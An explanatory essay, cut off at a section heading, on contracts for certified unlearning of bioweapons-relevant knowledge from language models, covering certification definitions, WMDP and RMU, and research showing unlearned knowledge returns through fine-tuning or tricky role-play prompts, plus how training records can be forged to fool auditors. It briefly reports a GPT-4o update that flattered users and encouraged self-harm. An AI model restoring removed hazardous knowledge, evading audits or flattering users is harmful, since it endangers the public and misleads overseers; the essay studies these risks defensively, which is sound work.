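# Durability and reversal risk in purchase contracts for certified machine unlearning

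## What a buyer of certified unlearning would be paying for

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model to remove specific knowledge or the influence of specific training data. The term dates from a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Most of the early work concerned privacy, because European data protection law lets people demand the deletion of their data, and a model may already have trained on it. Interest has since spread to hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In certified unlearning, the seller or an outside tester vouches that the unlearning meets a stated standard, which may be anything from a mathematical guarantee to a passed test.

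A government or a foundation could in principle pay a developer for such a removal. But researchers have repeatedly restored unlearned knowledge, sometimes with very little further training, so a buyer could pay in full for something that does not last. Buyers of carbon removal, who pay companies to take carbon dioxide out of the air and keep it out, know this problem well and have rules for it. How much of their experience applies to unlearning depends on exactly what the buyer gets.

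### How a model holds knowledge

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It calculates each prediction using adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, which start out random. In training, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the word that actually followed, and shifts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. If the text contains enough sentences about a certain virus, the weights end up with values that make true statements about that virus likely. The model's "knowledge" of the virus consists only of these values, which training produces without anyone writing facts into the model.

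A language model can memorise only a limited amount of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of fairly small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Some of the training data were random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so the models could retain them only by memorising them. GPT-type models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. The paper's example of a modern model has 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. If the same rate holds at that size, the model has room for about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one part in two thousand of the text. Morris and colleagues also found that once a model's capacity fills up, it retains less about individual passages and picks up reusable patterns instead. This matters to a buyer because the model contains no separate file on a given pathogen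 that a developer could find and delete. The same weights also serve ordinary biology, and some of the hazardous knowledge may follow from ordinary knowledge.

### Refusal training and unlearning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, using the same procedure on different text and much less of it. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant and to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. To teach refusal, they train the model on examples of such requests paired with refusals until it is likely to refuse similar ones.

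Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the places inside a model where stored facts enter the calculation. They gave the model a false statement ("The city of Seattle is in France") and replaced its internal state at one point with the state from a matching true statement about Paris. If the swap moved the answer from "false" towards "true", that place mattered for the fact. They mapped these places in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B before and after the fine-tuning that made it an assistant, and the two maps were almost identical, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Refusal corresponds to a particular direction in the model's internal states, and this direction did differ between the two versions. Earlier research had shown that someone with access to those states can use the direction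 to switch refusals off. The experiment tested simple facts about cities, numbers and translations, and knowledge of laboratory procedures may behave differently. Still, it gives a buyer good reason not to accept a model's refusals as proof that the knowledge has been removed.

Unlearning is supposed to act on the knowledge itself. The crudest method runs training backwards on the text to be forgotten, which makes that text less likely but tends to damage the rest of the model too. A more careful method, representation misdirection, disrupts the internal states that the model forms when it processes hazardous text and keeps its states for other text roughly unchanged. Both methods are forms of fine-tuning, so the name "unlearning" does little to guarantee that the knowledge has been removed. Du and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained to avoid toxic language still had the components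 that promoted toxicity and had merely learned to bypass them.

Unlearning is usually considered fully successful if the model matches a reference model trained in the same way but without the hazardous data. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have used "unlearning" for two different goals. "Untraining" removes the influence of particular examples, while "unlearning" in their stricter sense removes the whole body of knowledge that the examples represent. Suppose a developer perfectly untrains ten virology papers from a model that read ten thousand. The result matches a model that never saw those ten but still knows virology. That would satisfy an author who wanted the ten papers removed, but it is nearly worthless to a buyer worried about weapons, who needs unlearning in the stricter sense. Yet Triantafillou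 and colleagues concede that in practice nobody may be able to list every training example that carries the unwanted knowledge. The buyer's specification therefore has to set the boundaries of a subject, and part of the price pays for setting them.

### Why anyone would pay

Most of the benefit of removing weapons knowledge goes to people who have no dealings with the developer, but the developer has to spend the engineering time and may end up with a model that is worse at legitimate biology. Suppose, as an invented example, that removal costs a developer $8 million and lowers the expected harm from the model by $50 million, of which the developer would have borne $1 million through lawsuits and lost reputation. Without a payment, the developer loses $7 million by removing the knowledge. A payment between $7 million and $49 million would change its decision and still leave everyone else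 better off.

This is the standard economics of a public good, and writers on AI have applied it to safety work generally. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes safety research as a public good that creates a coordination problem for developers, and proposes that government match their spending on it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats underinvestment in safety among competing firms as a familiar mechanism and aims to measure its size.

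In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) judge that private actors currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for models that anyone can download. They read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. None of the reports mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only one family, OpenAI's gpt-oss, came with published tests of the effects of tampering. They note that developers may have done such work without reporting it.

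But developers also have some interest in preventing harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. A buyer should therefore ask whether the developer would have done the work without payment. In the invented example, a developer that expected to bear $9 million of the harm would need no payment.

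### Promising to buy in advance

An advance purchase commitment, more often called an advance market commitment, is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or exists only in small amounts, if it meets a stated specification. Unlike a grant, which pays for effort, a commitment in its pure form pays only for delivery, so the seller carries the risk of failure and the buyer must define success in advance. The best-known current example is Frontier, a company that buys carbon removal on behalf of other companies. It launched in 2022 to signal at least $1 billion of revenue for removal companies "if they can build and deliver" (Orrick, *Frontier Climate LLC Shares Carbon Removal Offtake Agreement Template*, 2024). The title of Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* indicates that its target has since grown, and the AI developer Anthropic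 is among its backers. In its first purchase agreement of this type, Frontier arranged for buyers to pay Charm Industrial $53 million to permanently remove 112,000 tons of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2030, or about $473 a ton.

Carbon removal is the natural comparison for unlearning because in both trades the buyer cannot see the product. Under the terms in Frontier's *How to participate*, a customer receives tons "retired on your behalf", which means Frontier takes them off the market so nobody else can claim them. The customer relies on somebody's measurements, and on the carbon staying where the seller put it.

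It is hard to check whether a model has unlearned something. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught a small model the biographies of invented authors, then used four methods to make it forget some of them. On plain questions, several methods scored above 0.91, on a scale where values near 1 mean that the model behaves like one that never saw the biographies. The researchers then had a second model write trickier prompts, using role-play, false claims of authority or multiple-choice questions. With these prompts, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the unlearned models' responses leaked the facts, compared with 87.5% for the model with no unlearning. The test used only 40 questions about two authors, and the automatic judge of leakage agreed with a human check in only seven of ten cases. Even so, a buyer who had relied on the first test would have thought the product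 nearly perfect. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, warns that passing current benchmarks does not prove the information can never be recovered.

The comparison with carbon removal has limits. Stored carbon escapes through fire, leaks or neglect, whereas unlearned knowledge may come back because someone deliberately restores it. The value of a cleaned model also depends heavily on what other models are available, since a would-be attacker can download an equally capable one that still has the knowledge, while a ton of carbon dioxide removed counts the same whatever other companies emit.

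### No contract yet

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public purchase contract, tender or prize for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. Past unlearning competitions had other aims. Google's *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* (2023) asked entrants to make a model forget a subset of its training images, to protect the people concerned. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) asked them to make language models forget creative writing, made-up personal details such as phone numbers, and some real documents from the training data. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggested rewards of millions or even billions of dollars for breakthroughs in AI safety, but did not single out unlearning.

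The closest thing to a buyer's specification is the section on robust unlearning in *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for grant proposals from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The section gives biological weapons as a motive and sets a test for unlearning methods. A hostile team receives the model's weights and some of the removed facts, then tries by any means to restore the others. If the team recovers facts it never received, they must still have been in the weights, and the method has failed. Open Philanthropy wrote that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information. However, the call funds research, so researchers don't have to repay their grants if their methods fail the test.

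### An invented contract

There is no real contract to describe, so this example is invented. A public-interest buyer, such as a government agency or foundation, agrees to pay a developer $10 million for removing knowledge useful for biological weapons from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. The buyer does not own the model and may never use it. It pays so that the version people download lacks that knowledge. On the invented figures above, $10 million is a good price because the developer comes out $3 million ahead and everyone else $39 million ahead. But those figures assume that the removal lasts for as long as people use the model. If the expected harm is spread evenly over that time and the knowledge returns after a tenth of it, the benefit to everyone else, before subtracting the payment, falls from $49 million to $4.9 million, about half of what the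 buyer paid.

The contract covers only what is in the model's weights. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them effectively when given a textbook or scientific paper. Removing knowledge from the weights doesn't prevent a user who can find the right documents from supplying them.

When the same purchase is for a hosted model, which the developer runs on its own computers and offers only through its own interface, unlearning is one layer of protection among several. The developer can also filter what goes in and out, check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who misuse the model. It can also fix problems after release. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and which OpenAI replaced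 with the previous version. OpenAI could not have done that with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. Whether unlearning in a hosted model withstands further training matters mainly if a thief copies the weights or the developer sells customers the ability to fine-tune.

A different worry for the buyer of a hosted model is that the developer can update it at any time, and an update could bring the knowledge back without anyone outside noticing. Independent testers can examine the weights only if the developer lets them. With an open-weight model, the buyer can keep a copy of what the developer delivered, and any laboratory can test it years later.

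That copy does not decay, but the developer cannot control what other people do with theirs. Users can remove any filter that comes with the download. Fine-tuning can often cheaply undo protections added after the main training, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim can only be to make this onerous. If they are right, the $10 million can make the knowledge harder to recover but cannot guarantee its permanent absence. The contract therefore has to state how much computing power, data, time and skill an attacker would need to recover it.

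## What "certified" can mean

A seller that calls a removal "certified" may have a mathematical proof about its unlearning procedure, a set of passed tests, or a statement from an independent body that the proof or tests are in order. These protect the buyer to very different degrees. Proofs are the strongest evidence, but so far they work only for small models and for lists of training documents. Tests work on any model, but a passed test means only that a particular tester failed to find the knowledge. An independent statement gives the buyer more reason to trust the seller's evidence but doesn't make that evidence stronger.

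### A guarantee about probabilities

A widely used mathematical definition comes from Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. They were working on privacy, and they began from the fact that training involves chance. Two runs on the same data, with different random choices along the way, end in different models. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether an unlearned model is identical to the reference model, the one trained without the unwanted data. Guo and colleagues ask instead whether the unlearning procedure produces each kind of model about as often as training without the data would. Their definition requires, for every set of models T:

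e^(−ε) ≤ P[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] ÷ P[A(D without x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε

Here D is the training data and x is the item to remove. A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the original model and A(D without x) is the reference model. M is the unlearning procedure, which takes the original model, the data and the item, and returns an unlearned model. T can be any group of models, such as all those that answer a certain question correctly. P is the probability that the resulting model is in that group. ε (epsilon) limits how far this probability may differ between the unlearned model and the reference model, and e is the constant 2.718. At ε = 0 the two probabilities must be equal, which retraining from scratch achieves. At ε = 0.1 they may differ by about a tenth, and at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7. A looser version also allows a small probability δ (delta) that the limit fails.

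In an invented example, 2% of reference models would correctly answer a question about one step in growing a dangerous virus. With ε = 1, the chance that the unlearned model answers correctly must lie between 0.7% and 5.4%, which is 2% divided and multiplied by 2.718. A δ of 0.00001 would widen that range by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. The buyer would probably be satisfied with this range.

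Now suppose that 90% of reference models could work out the answer from ordinary virology. The formula applies to wrong answers too, so the reference models' 10% failure rate means that the unlearned model's chance of failing must be between 3.7% and 27%. The same certificate therefore requires its chance of answering correctly to be between 73% and 96%. The guarantee can hold while the hazardous knowledge stays in the model, provided that the reference model has it too.

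Guo and colleagues also explain why the definition compares probabilities instead of measuring the distance between two sets of weights. In a simple model with one weight for each training example, a weight stays at exactly zero if the model wasn't trained on its example. An unlearning method might shrink that weight to almost zero, which brings the model very close to the reference. But anyone who looks at the weight can see that it isn't zero and infer that the example was in the training data.

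### How far the proof extends

Guo and colleagues proved that a fast unlearning procedure meets their definition for linear models, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results. The proof also requires a bowl-shaped measure of error with a single lowest point, where training ends. The procedure estimates where that point would be without the removed item and moves the weights there in one step. The estimate is slightly off, and the discrepancy could reveal something about the item. To hide it, the developer has to add random noise during the original training, so the method cannot be applied to a model trained without that noise.

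The misses also add up, and the developer has to retrain once they exceed a preset limit. In one test on a linear model that classified photographs of scenes, the procedure could handle more than 10,000 removals before retraining, but the preparation lowered the model's accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%.

Neural networks, including all large language models, have error surfaces with many low points, a case Guo and colleagues listed as unsolved. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no assumption about the surface's shape. It continues training the finished model on only the data to be kept, while capping the size of the weights or of each update and adding random noise at every step. The cap limits how much influence the removed data can have had, and the noise gradually obscures that influence. Once the noise has brought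 ε and δ down to the target, the model returns to ordinary training on the kept data to recover lost accuracy. In one run, accuracy fell almost to zero before it recovered.

Their tests used ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters that classified small images. The larger one reached 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. They also tried a bigger image network that other researchers had already trained on public data, but left it unchanged and unlearned only from three small layers added on top. On the harder of two image sets, their method took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, compared with 34 for retraining.

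Llama-3.1-8B has about 400,000 times as many parameters as the 20,000-parameter network. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that very large models are a challenge for their method, as they are for other privacy techniques that rely on added noise. Work on the loss of accuracy continues, for example in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026). But as of December 2026, there appears to be no way to get this kind of guarantee for a language model of commercial size except by retraining it.

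A buyer offered such a guarantee would also need to ask which reference model it uses. Guo and colleagues compare the unlearned model with one simply retrained without the data, so their guarantee implies that the unlearned model is about as useful as a retrained one. Koloskova and colleagues mainly compare it with a model retrained without the data and then put through the same noisy procedure. Any damage from the procedure then affects both models, so the buyer can't tell from the guarantee whether the delivered model still works well.

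### Listed documents and scattered knowledge

Even a proof that worked at full scale would cover only the training documents on the developer's list. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing documents does not reliably prevent a model from producing what was in them, because models generalise from what remains. Its example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, so CommonCanvas is in effect a reference model for removing those images. It could still produce a likeness of Mickey Mouse when asked, because the data included people's personal photographs of the character.

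Hazardous knowledge raises the same problem. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry course teaches enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. A developer could add all of chemistry to the list, but the resulting model would be useless to chemists.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with animals. Suppose a model has learned that a tiger is a big, striped cat and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer who removes everything about tigers has to leave "big", "striped" and "cat", because the model uses them for other animals. A user can then describe a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers as before. This would work even on a model retrained from scratch on data that never mentions tigers. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that unlearning cannot replace filters on a model's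 inputs and outputs. Such filters are little help with an open-weight model, because users can remove them.

*UnUnlearning* presents an argument without measurements, and the argument probably applies to some kinds of knowledge more than others. A capable model may be able to derive a formula from general chemistry, but it is less likely to derive a temperature or an ingredient that laboratories found only by trial and error. In the textbook experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, the user had to supply such facts. Users will need to supply less as models get better at reasoning.

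The value of a guarantee therefore depends on how the developer chooses which data to list for removal. Suppose two honest developers receive the instruction "remove knowledge useful for biological weapons". One lists 2,000 papers and the other 200,000. If each retrains from scratch without the papers it listed, both can truthfully claim ε = 0, but the first developer's model may still answer most of the questions that worry the buyer.

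The formula also applies only to the model as the unlearning procedure leaves it. If somebody downloads the model and trains it on virology papers, it will learn from them. The reference model would too, so the two can remain as similar as the certificate guarantees while both acquire the knowledge. This hardly matters to a person who wanted a private phone number removed, since anyone who trains the model on that number must already have it. It matters much more to a buyer worried about weapons, because an attacker may have access to published papers but be unable to understand or apply them without the model's help.

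### Why an auditor needs more than the weights

Suppose the seller reports that it ran a certified procedure with ε = 1. The buyer cannot confirm this by examining the delivered model, because ε describes how often the procedure would produce various models and the buyer has only one. To check it directly in the invented case above, the buyer would have to train hundreds of reference models to estimate that 2% of them answer the question, and training even one large model is very expensive. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes definitions that depend on a retrained model as "generally not auditable" and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead.

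Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) identified a deeper problem in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. The same weights can result from different training data. Training usually proceeds in small batches. At each step, the computer works out how every example in the batch would shift the weights and applies the average. Different batches can have the same average. For example, a batch of two examples that would raise a weight by 1 and by 3 has the same effect on it as a batch of two that would each raise it by 2.

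A dishonest developer can forge a training record that omits the unwanted example. The developer finds every batch in the original record that contained the example and substitutes one that would have shifted the weights by almost the same amount. The altered record leads to the same final weights, so those weights are consistent both with having used the example and with never having used it. An auditor who recalculates each step will accept the altered record, because different computers round numbers differently and the auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies.

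Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a chosen image, they assembled random batches without it and kept the one whose effect was closest to the original batch's. With large batches, the weights after the forged step were only about 0.000001 from the real ones. Even when they drew replacements from 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the full set, the distance stayed below 0.0001.

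These results have limits. Thudi and colleagues forged the removal of single images from a tiny network, and they acknowledge that a stricter check might catch this attack. Their proof also applies to replacement examples from the same source as the originals, and harmless documents may be much worse at reproducing the effect of thousands of virology papers. A buyer worried about weapons cares mainly about what the weights can do. If the model really lacked the knowledge, it would not matter how the developer had achieved that. The procedure matters for certification because the mathematical guarantee depends on it, and Thudi and colleagues conclude that certified methods need a separate check that the developer actually followed it.

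An ordinary log is not enough for that check, since the developer can write a new one. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which the developer can prove exactly which data went into a calculation, combined with controls on where the data came from. They left the details to later research, and work on auditing continues, for example in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). Applied to the purchase of a certified removal, their argument suggests that an auditor would need at least:

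- a digital fingerprint of the full training data (a short code that changes if anyone alters the data), deposited before training begins
- the list of documents to remove, and the rule for choosing them
- the unlearning program and its settings, including the caps, the amount of noise and the number of steps
- proof that the program ran once, on the stated data, with noise that the developer did not choose
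- fingerprints of the weights before and after unlearning, so that the auditor can match the records to the model that people download.

The proof relies on randomness in the unlearning procedure, so the developer must not be able to choose the result it prefers. If the developer ran the procedure fifty times and delivered the model that was best at biology, the true guarantee would be weaker than the stated ε.

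### What a passed test shows

Until proofs work for large models, their certificates will normally rest on tests. Bogen and colleagues note that evaluations of unlearning for safety often use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from descriptions of how an attacker would proceed, which in biology ran from choosing an agent through designing, building and testing it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

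The test is a proxy, because publishing questions about how to make weapons would itself be dangerous. Its questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as something an attacker would have to learn first, a less sensitive topic in the same field, or a single component of a weapon. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This result supports the proxy, though it comes from only two models and one unlearning method.

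Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They are more cautious about high scores, since a model may know the facts without being able to combine them into a plan. For a buyer, however, a low score needs more caution.

One reason is that exams are normally easy to fail, and here the seller is paid when the model fails. A model that picks answers at random scores about 25%, and so does one that always chooses A, if the correct answers are evenly spread. Researchers therefore also give the model a general-knowledge test to check that the unlearning has not broken it. But a model that breaks only when discussing viruses could still do well on most of that test.

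The usual scoring method makes this worse because it records only which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates as most likely. Unlearning can bring scores close to 25% by disrupting that choice while leaving the facts in the weights. Li and colleagues anticipated this objection and found little hidden knowledge when they searched the model's internal states. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract the answers to two questions. The search failed, but the unlearned model responded with gibberish. This is a sign of disruption, because a reference model that had never read about the subject would more likely have given wrong answers in normal sentences.

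An average can also hide a few important answers. On a test of 1,000 four-option questions, a model that knows 40 answers and guesses the other 960 is expected to score 28%, since a quarter of 960 is 240. That is close to the 25% expected from guessing alone. Whether this is acceptable depends on which 40 answers the model knows.

Unlearning may also remove only what the test covers. For biology, Li and colleagues had the model unlearn a collection of papers that the question writers had also used. A low score afterwards is much weaker evidence that the model has lost hazardous knowledge from other sources. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses the text collections supplied with WMDP for unlearning and then measures success by multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP, using two small models, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B.

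Finally, real users do not ask multiple-choice questions. Bogen and colleagues object that the format leaves out users who supply some information themselves and ask the model to reason from it. Gupta and colleagues showed with trickier prompts that the form of a question can matter a great deal.

WMDP is still useful as an easy first check, because a high score after unlearning is strong evidence that the removal failed. A low score can justify further testing but should not trigger payment by itself. The conclusions that further testing can support depend on the attack budget, meaning the compute, data, time and skill that testers may use to try to restore the knowledge. If a certificate omits the attack budget, the buyer cannot judge how hard the testers tried.

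### What an independent body can add

Many buyers could not check a proof or run demanding tests themselves. Thudi and colleagues expect that verifying a training run would cost too much for an ordinary user, and suggest that a trusted regulator could do it on users' behalf. The regulator might also be allowed to inspect training data that a developer would refuse to show a customer. But if it only confirms that a model scored 26% on WMDP, the buyer still doesn't know whether the model has lost the knowledge.

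The wording of the certificate therefore matters more than the signer's reputation. In the invented $10 million contract, a certificate stating that the model "contains no knowledge useful for biological weapons" would be worthless, because no proof or test could establish that. A usable certificate would identify the model file by its fingerprint and state what the independent body checked. If it relied on a proof, it would give ε, δ, the list of documents and the reference model, and confirm that the body had verified the run. If it relied on tests, it might state that four specialists, two of them virologists, spent a month and $50,000 of computing trying to recover the answers to 500 unpublished questions by any method, including further training. It would also report how many answers they recovered. A buyer could compare that attack budget with what a real attacker might have, and another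 laboratory could repeat the attempt.

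## How unlearned knowledge comes back

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a model until it stops giving the unwanted answers. This training targets the model's outputs and takes little account of how the weights produce them. For example, a model may stop naming the host of a virus because the association has been erased from its weights, or because a later step in the calculation has been disrupted while the association remains. Disruption usually needs smaller changes to the weights, which do less damage to the abilities the developer wants to keep. Many methods therefore suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, and anything that undoes the disruption brings the knowledge back.

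### RMU, a worked example

Li and colleagues published their WMDP questions together with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which later evaluations have often used as a test case. When a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns the output of the previous layer into a new list of numbers, the internal state. RMU uses two copies of the same model, one frozen and one in training, and compares their states at a chosen layer. Training then minimises an error with two terms:

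L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average over hazardous text of ‖h_new − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over ordinary text of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

Here h_new is the state in the copy being trained, and h_old is the state in the frozen copy. The double bars with the small 2 stand for the squared distance between two vectors (lists of numbers). u is a random vector of length 1 that stays the same throughout, c sets how large the target is, and α sets how much the second term counts.

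The forget term pulls the states for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless target, so later layers can extract little from them. The retain term penalises any change in the states for ordinary text. In one model, Yi-34B, the states for hazardous biology grew abruptly after about 200 training steps, while those for harmless biology stayed close to the original. An earlier version of the method had pushed the states towards those of a "novice", but Li and colleagues then found that the direction hardly mattered and that the effect came from the size of the states. RMU makes the signal too strong for later layers to process, but its formula does not require the model to lose the facts.

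The scores looked very good. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU, on tests where guessing earns 25%.

| Model | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU, a broad exam) | Virology questions in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

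Accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell most of the way to the level of guessing, while accuracy on general knowledge questions fell by only one or two points. The exception was ordinary virology, which Li and colleagues had wanted to preserve. Accuracy there fell to the level of guessing in two of the three models, as one would expect if the method disrupts anything that resembles the hazardous text.

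RMU changes weights in only three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". To check, they took a model that had unlearned cybersecurity with the first version of their method and trained it further on the material it had unlearned. Its score recovered, and they concluded that RMU does not reduce the risk from open-weight models. They meant the method for hosted models, where the developer can repeat unlearning after any customer fine-tunes the model and before it answers any questions.

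Studies of the internals of models treated with other methods report a similar pattern. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) measured how far individual neurons, the small units that make up a layer, pushed a model towards or away from an unlearned answer. Unlearning tended to create neurons that pushed against the answer, while the ones that supported it remained. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), unlearning hardly changed the internal states in the first two-thirds of the layers, and the difference appeared only in the layers nearest the output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains mathematically why this is possible. Changes to the last stage of a model can remove almost all of the information visible in its answers, but they do not affect how much remains in the earlier stages.

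*SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that removing knowledge often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and may harm the model. Some methods are therefore designed only to suppress knowledge. A buyer can at least ask the seller whether its method is meant to remove knowledge or only suppress it.

### Telling hidden knowledge from absent knowledge

If a model regains its score after training on the material it had unlearned, Li and colleagues' check leaves it unclear whether the training uncovered knowledge the model still had or taught the material from scratch. Even the reference model would learn from such training.

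Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test that separates the two. They begin with a definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The information is gone if the unlearned weights would have been no different, apart from the chance variation in training, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols:

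I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the true answer, θ is the original set of weights, and U(θ) is the set after unlearning. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing helps to predict another. It is zero when the weights do not help to predict the answer.

To estimate this, Deeb and Roger collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. They have the model unlearn all the facts, then retrain it on some and test it only on the others. As in Open Philanthropy's test, any held-out facts that return must still have been in the weights. Retraining can reveal them because a method that suppresses a whole class of facts tends to do so in a shared way, and undoing the suppression for some facts undoes it for others.

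The test depends on the facts being independent. Deeb and Roger checked this for one collection of random names and birth years. After training on some of these facts, a model that had not previously seen any of them reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out birth years, not far above the 25% for guessing.

They then applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, to Llama 3 8B and retrained it on a few hundred questions. They measured success by the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method, whether the questions covered the dates of historical events, subjects from a general exam or a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In all cases, the unlearning was mild enough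 that it reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%.

Guessing inflates this number somewhat. In an invented example, the original model scores 75% and the unlearned one scores 66% after retraining, a recovery rate of 88%. A model with none of the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 33%. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the unlearned model has recovered 41 of 50 points, or 82%, which is still most of what the buyer would have paid to remove.

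In a test on historical dates, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of the unlearning method RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep fell to 25%. Retraining still recovered much of the unlearned knowledge. A seller therefore cannot cite severe damage to a model as proof that the knowledge is gone.

The results were different for the random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the model by fine-tuning before it could unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35%, about what guessing would produce, for two of the three methods, but it stayed high for RMU. They suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are less deeply embedded and easier to remove, but they tested only one such dataset. Many unlearning benchmarks use facts of this kind, including the invented author biographies in the leakage test by Gupta and colleagues. Good results on those benchmarks may overstate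 how well a method can remove virology learned from millions of documents.

Deeb and Roger also tried the test on knowledge they had hidden on purpose. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then locked those layers and ran unlearning on the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays dropped from 98% to 35%, though the first half still contained the facts, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

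A model that passes the test may still have hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could suppress each fact in a different part of the model, in which case exposing some facts might not expose others. The test also needs independent facts, and it doesn't work for skills such as programming. The need for independence matters for weapons knowledge because the steps of a laboratory procedure are connected, and a model retrained on some of them may learn something about the rest. So a high recovery rate is strong evidence that the removal failed, but a low one is weaker evidence that it succeeded.

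Fast recovery doesn't prove that knowledge was only hidden. Other researchers have used it as evidence, assuming that hidden knowledge returns quickly and absent knowledge slowly. Deeb and Roger object that nobody knows how fast recovery must be to indicate hidden knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the assumption can fail. They construct a simple mathematical model that contains no information about the answers but still learns them in one training step. They also show that two versions of a model can give identical answers yet learn at different speeds. Since even genuine removal doesn't guarantee slow recovery, a buyer who cares how long an attacker would need has to have that time measured directly.

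A model retrained without the unwanted facts can supply the missing standard of comparison. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which concerns databases of linked facts, gives this model and the unlearned model the same further training. If the unlearned model recovers more, the difference comes from something unlearning left behind. The paper describes earlier work on image classifiers in which further training on only the permitted data revived the forgotten material in most unlearned models, while the retrained model stayed robust. This comparison would be very expensive for a large language model.

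*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes knowledge as concealed if some prompt can bring it out, and as erased if none of the prompts tried can. By that standard RMU succeeds at erasure, although the paper notes that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. The definition is reasonable for a hosted model that customers can only prompt, but for an open-weight model it leaves out the attacks that matter most, such as fine-tuning.

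### What tampering tests have found

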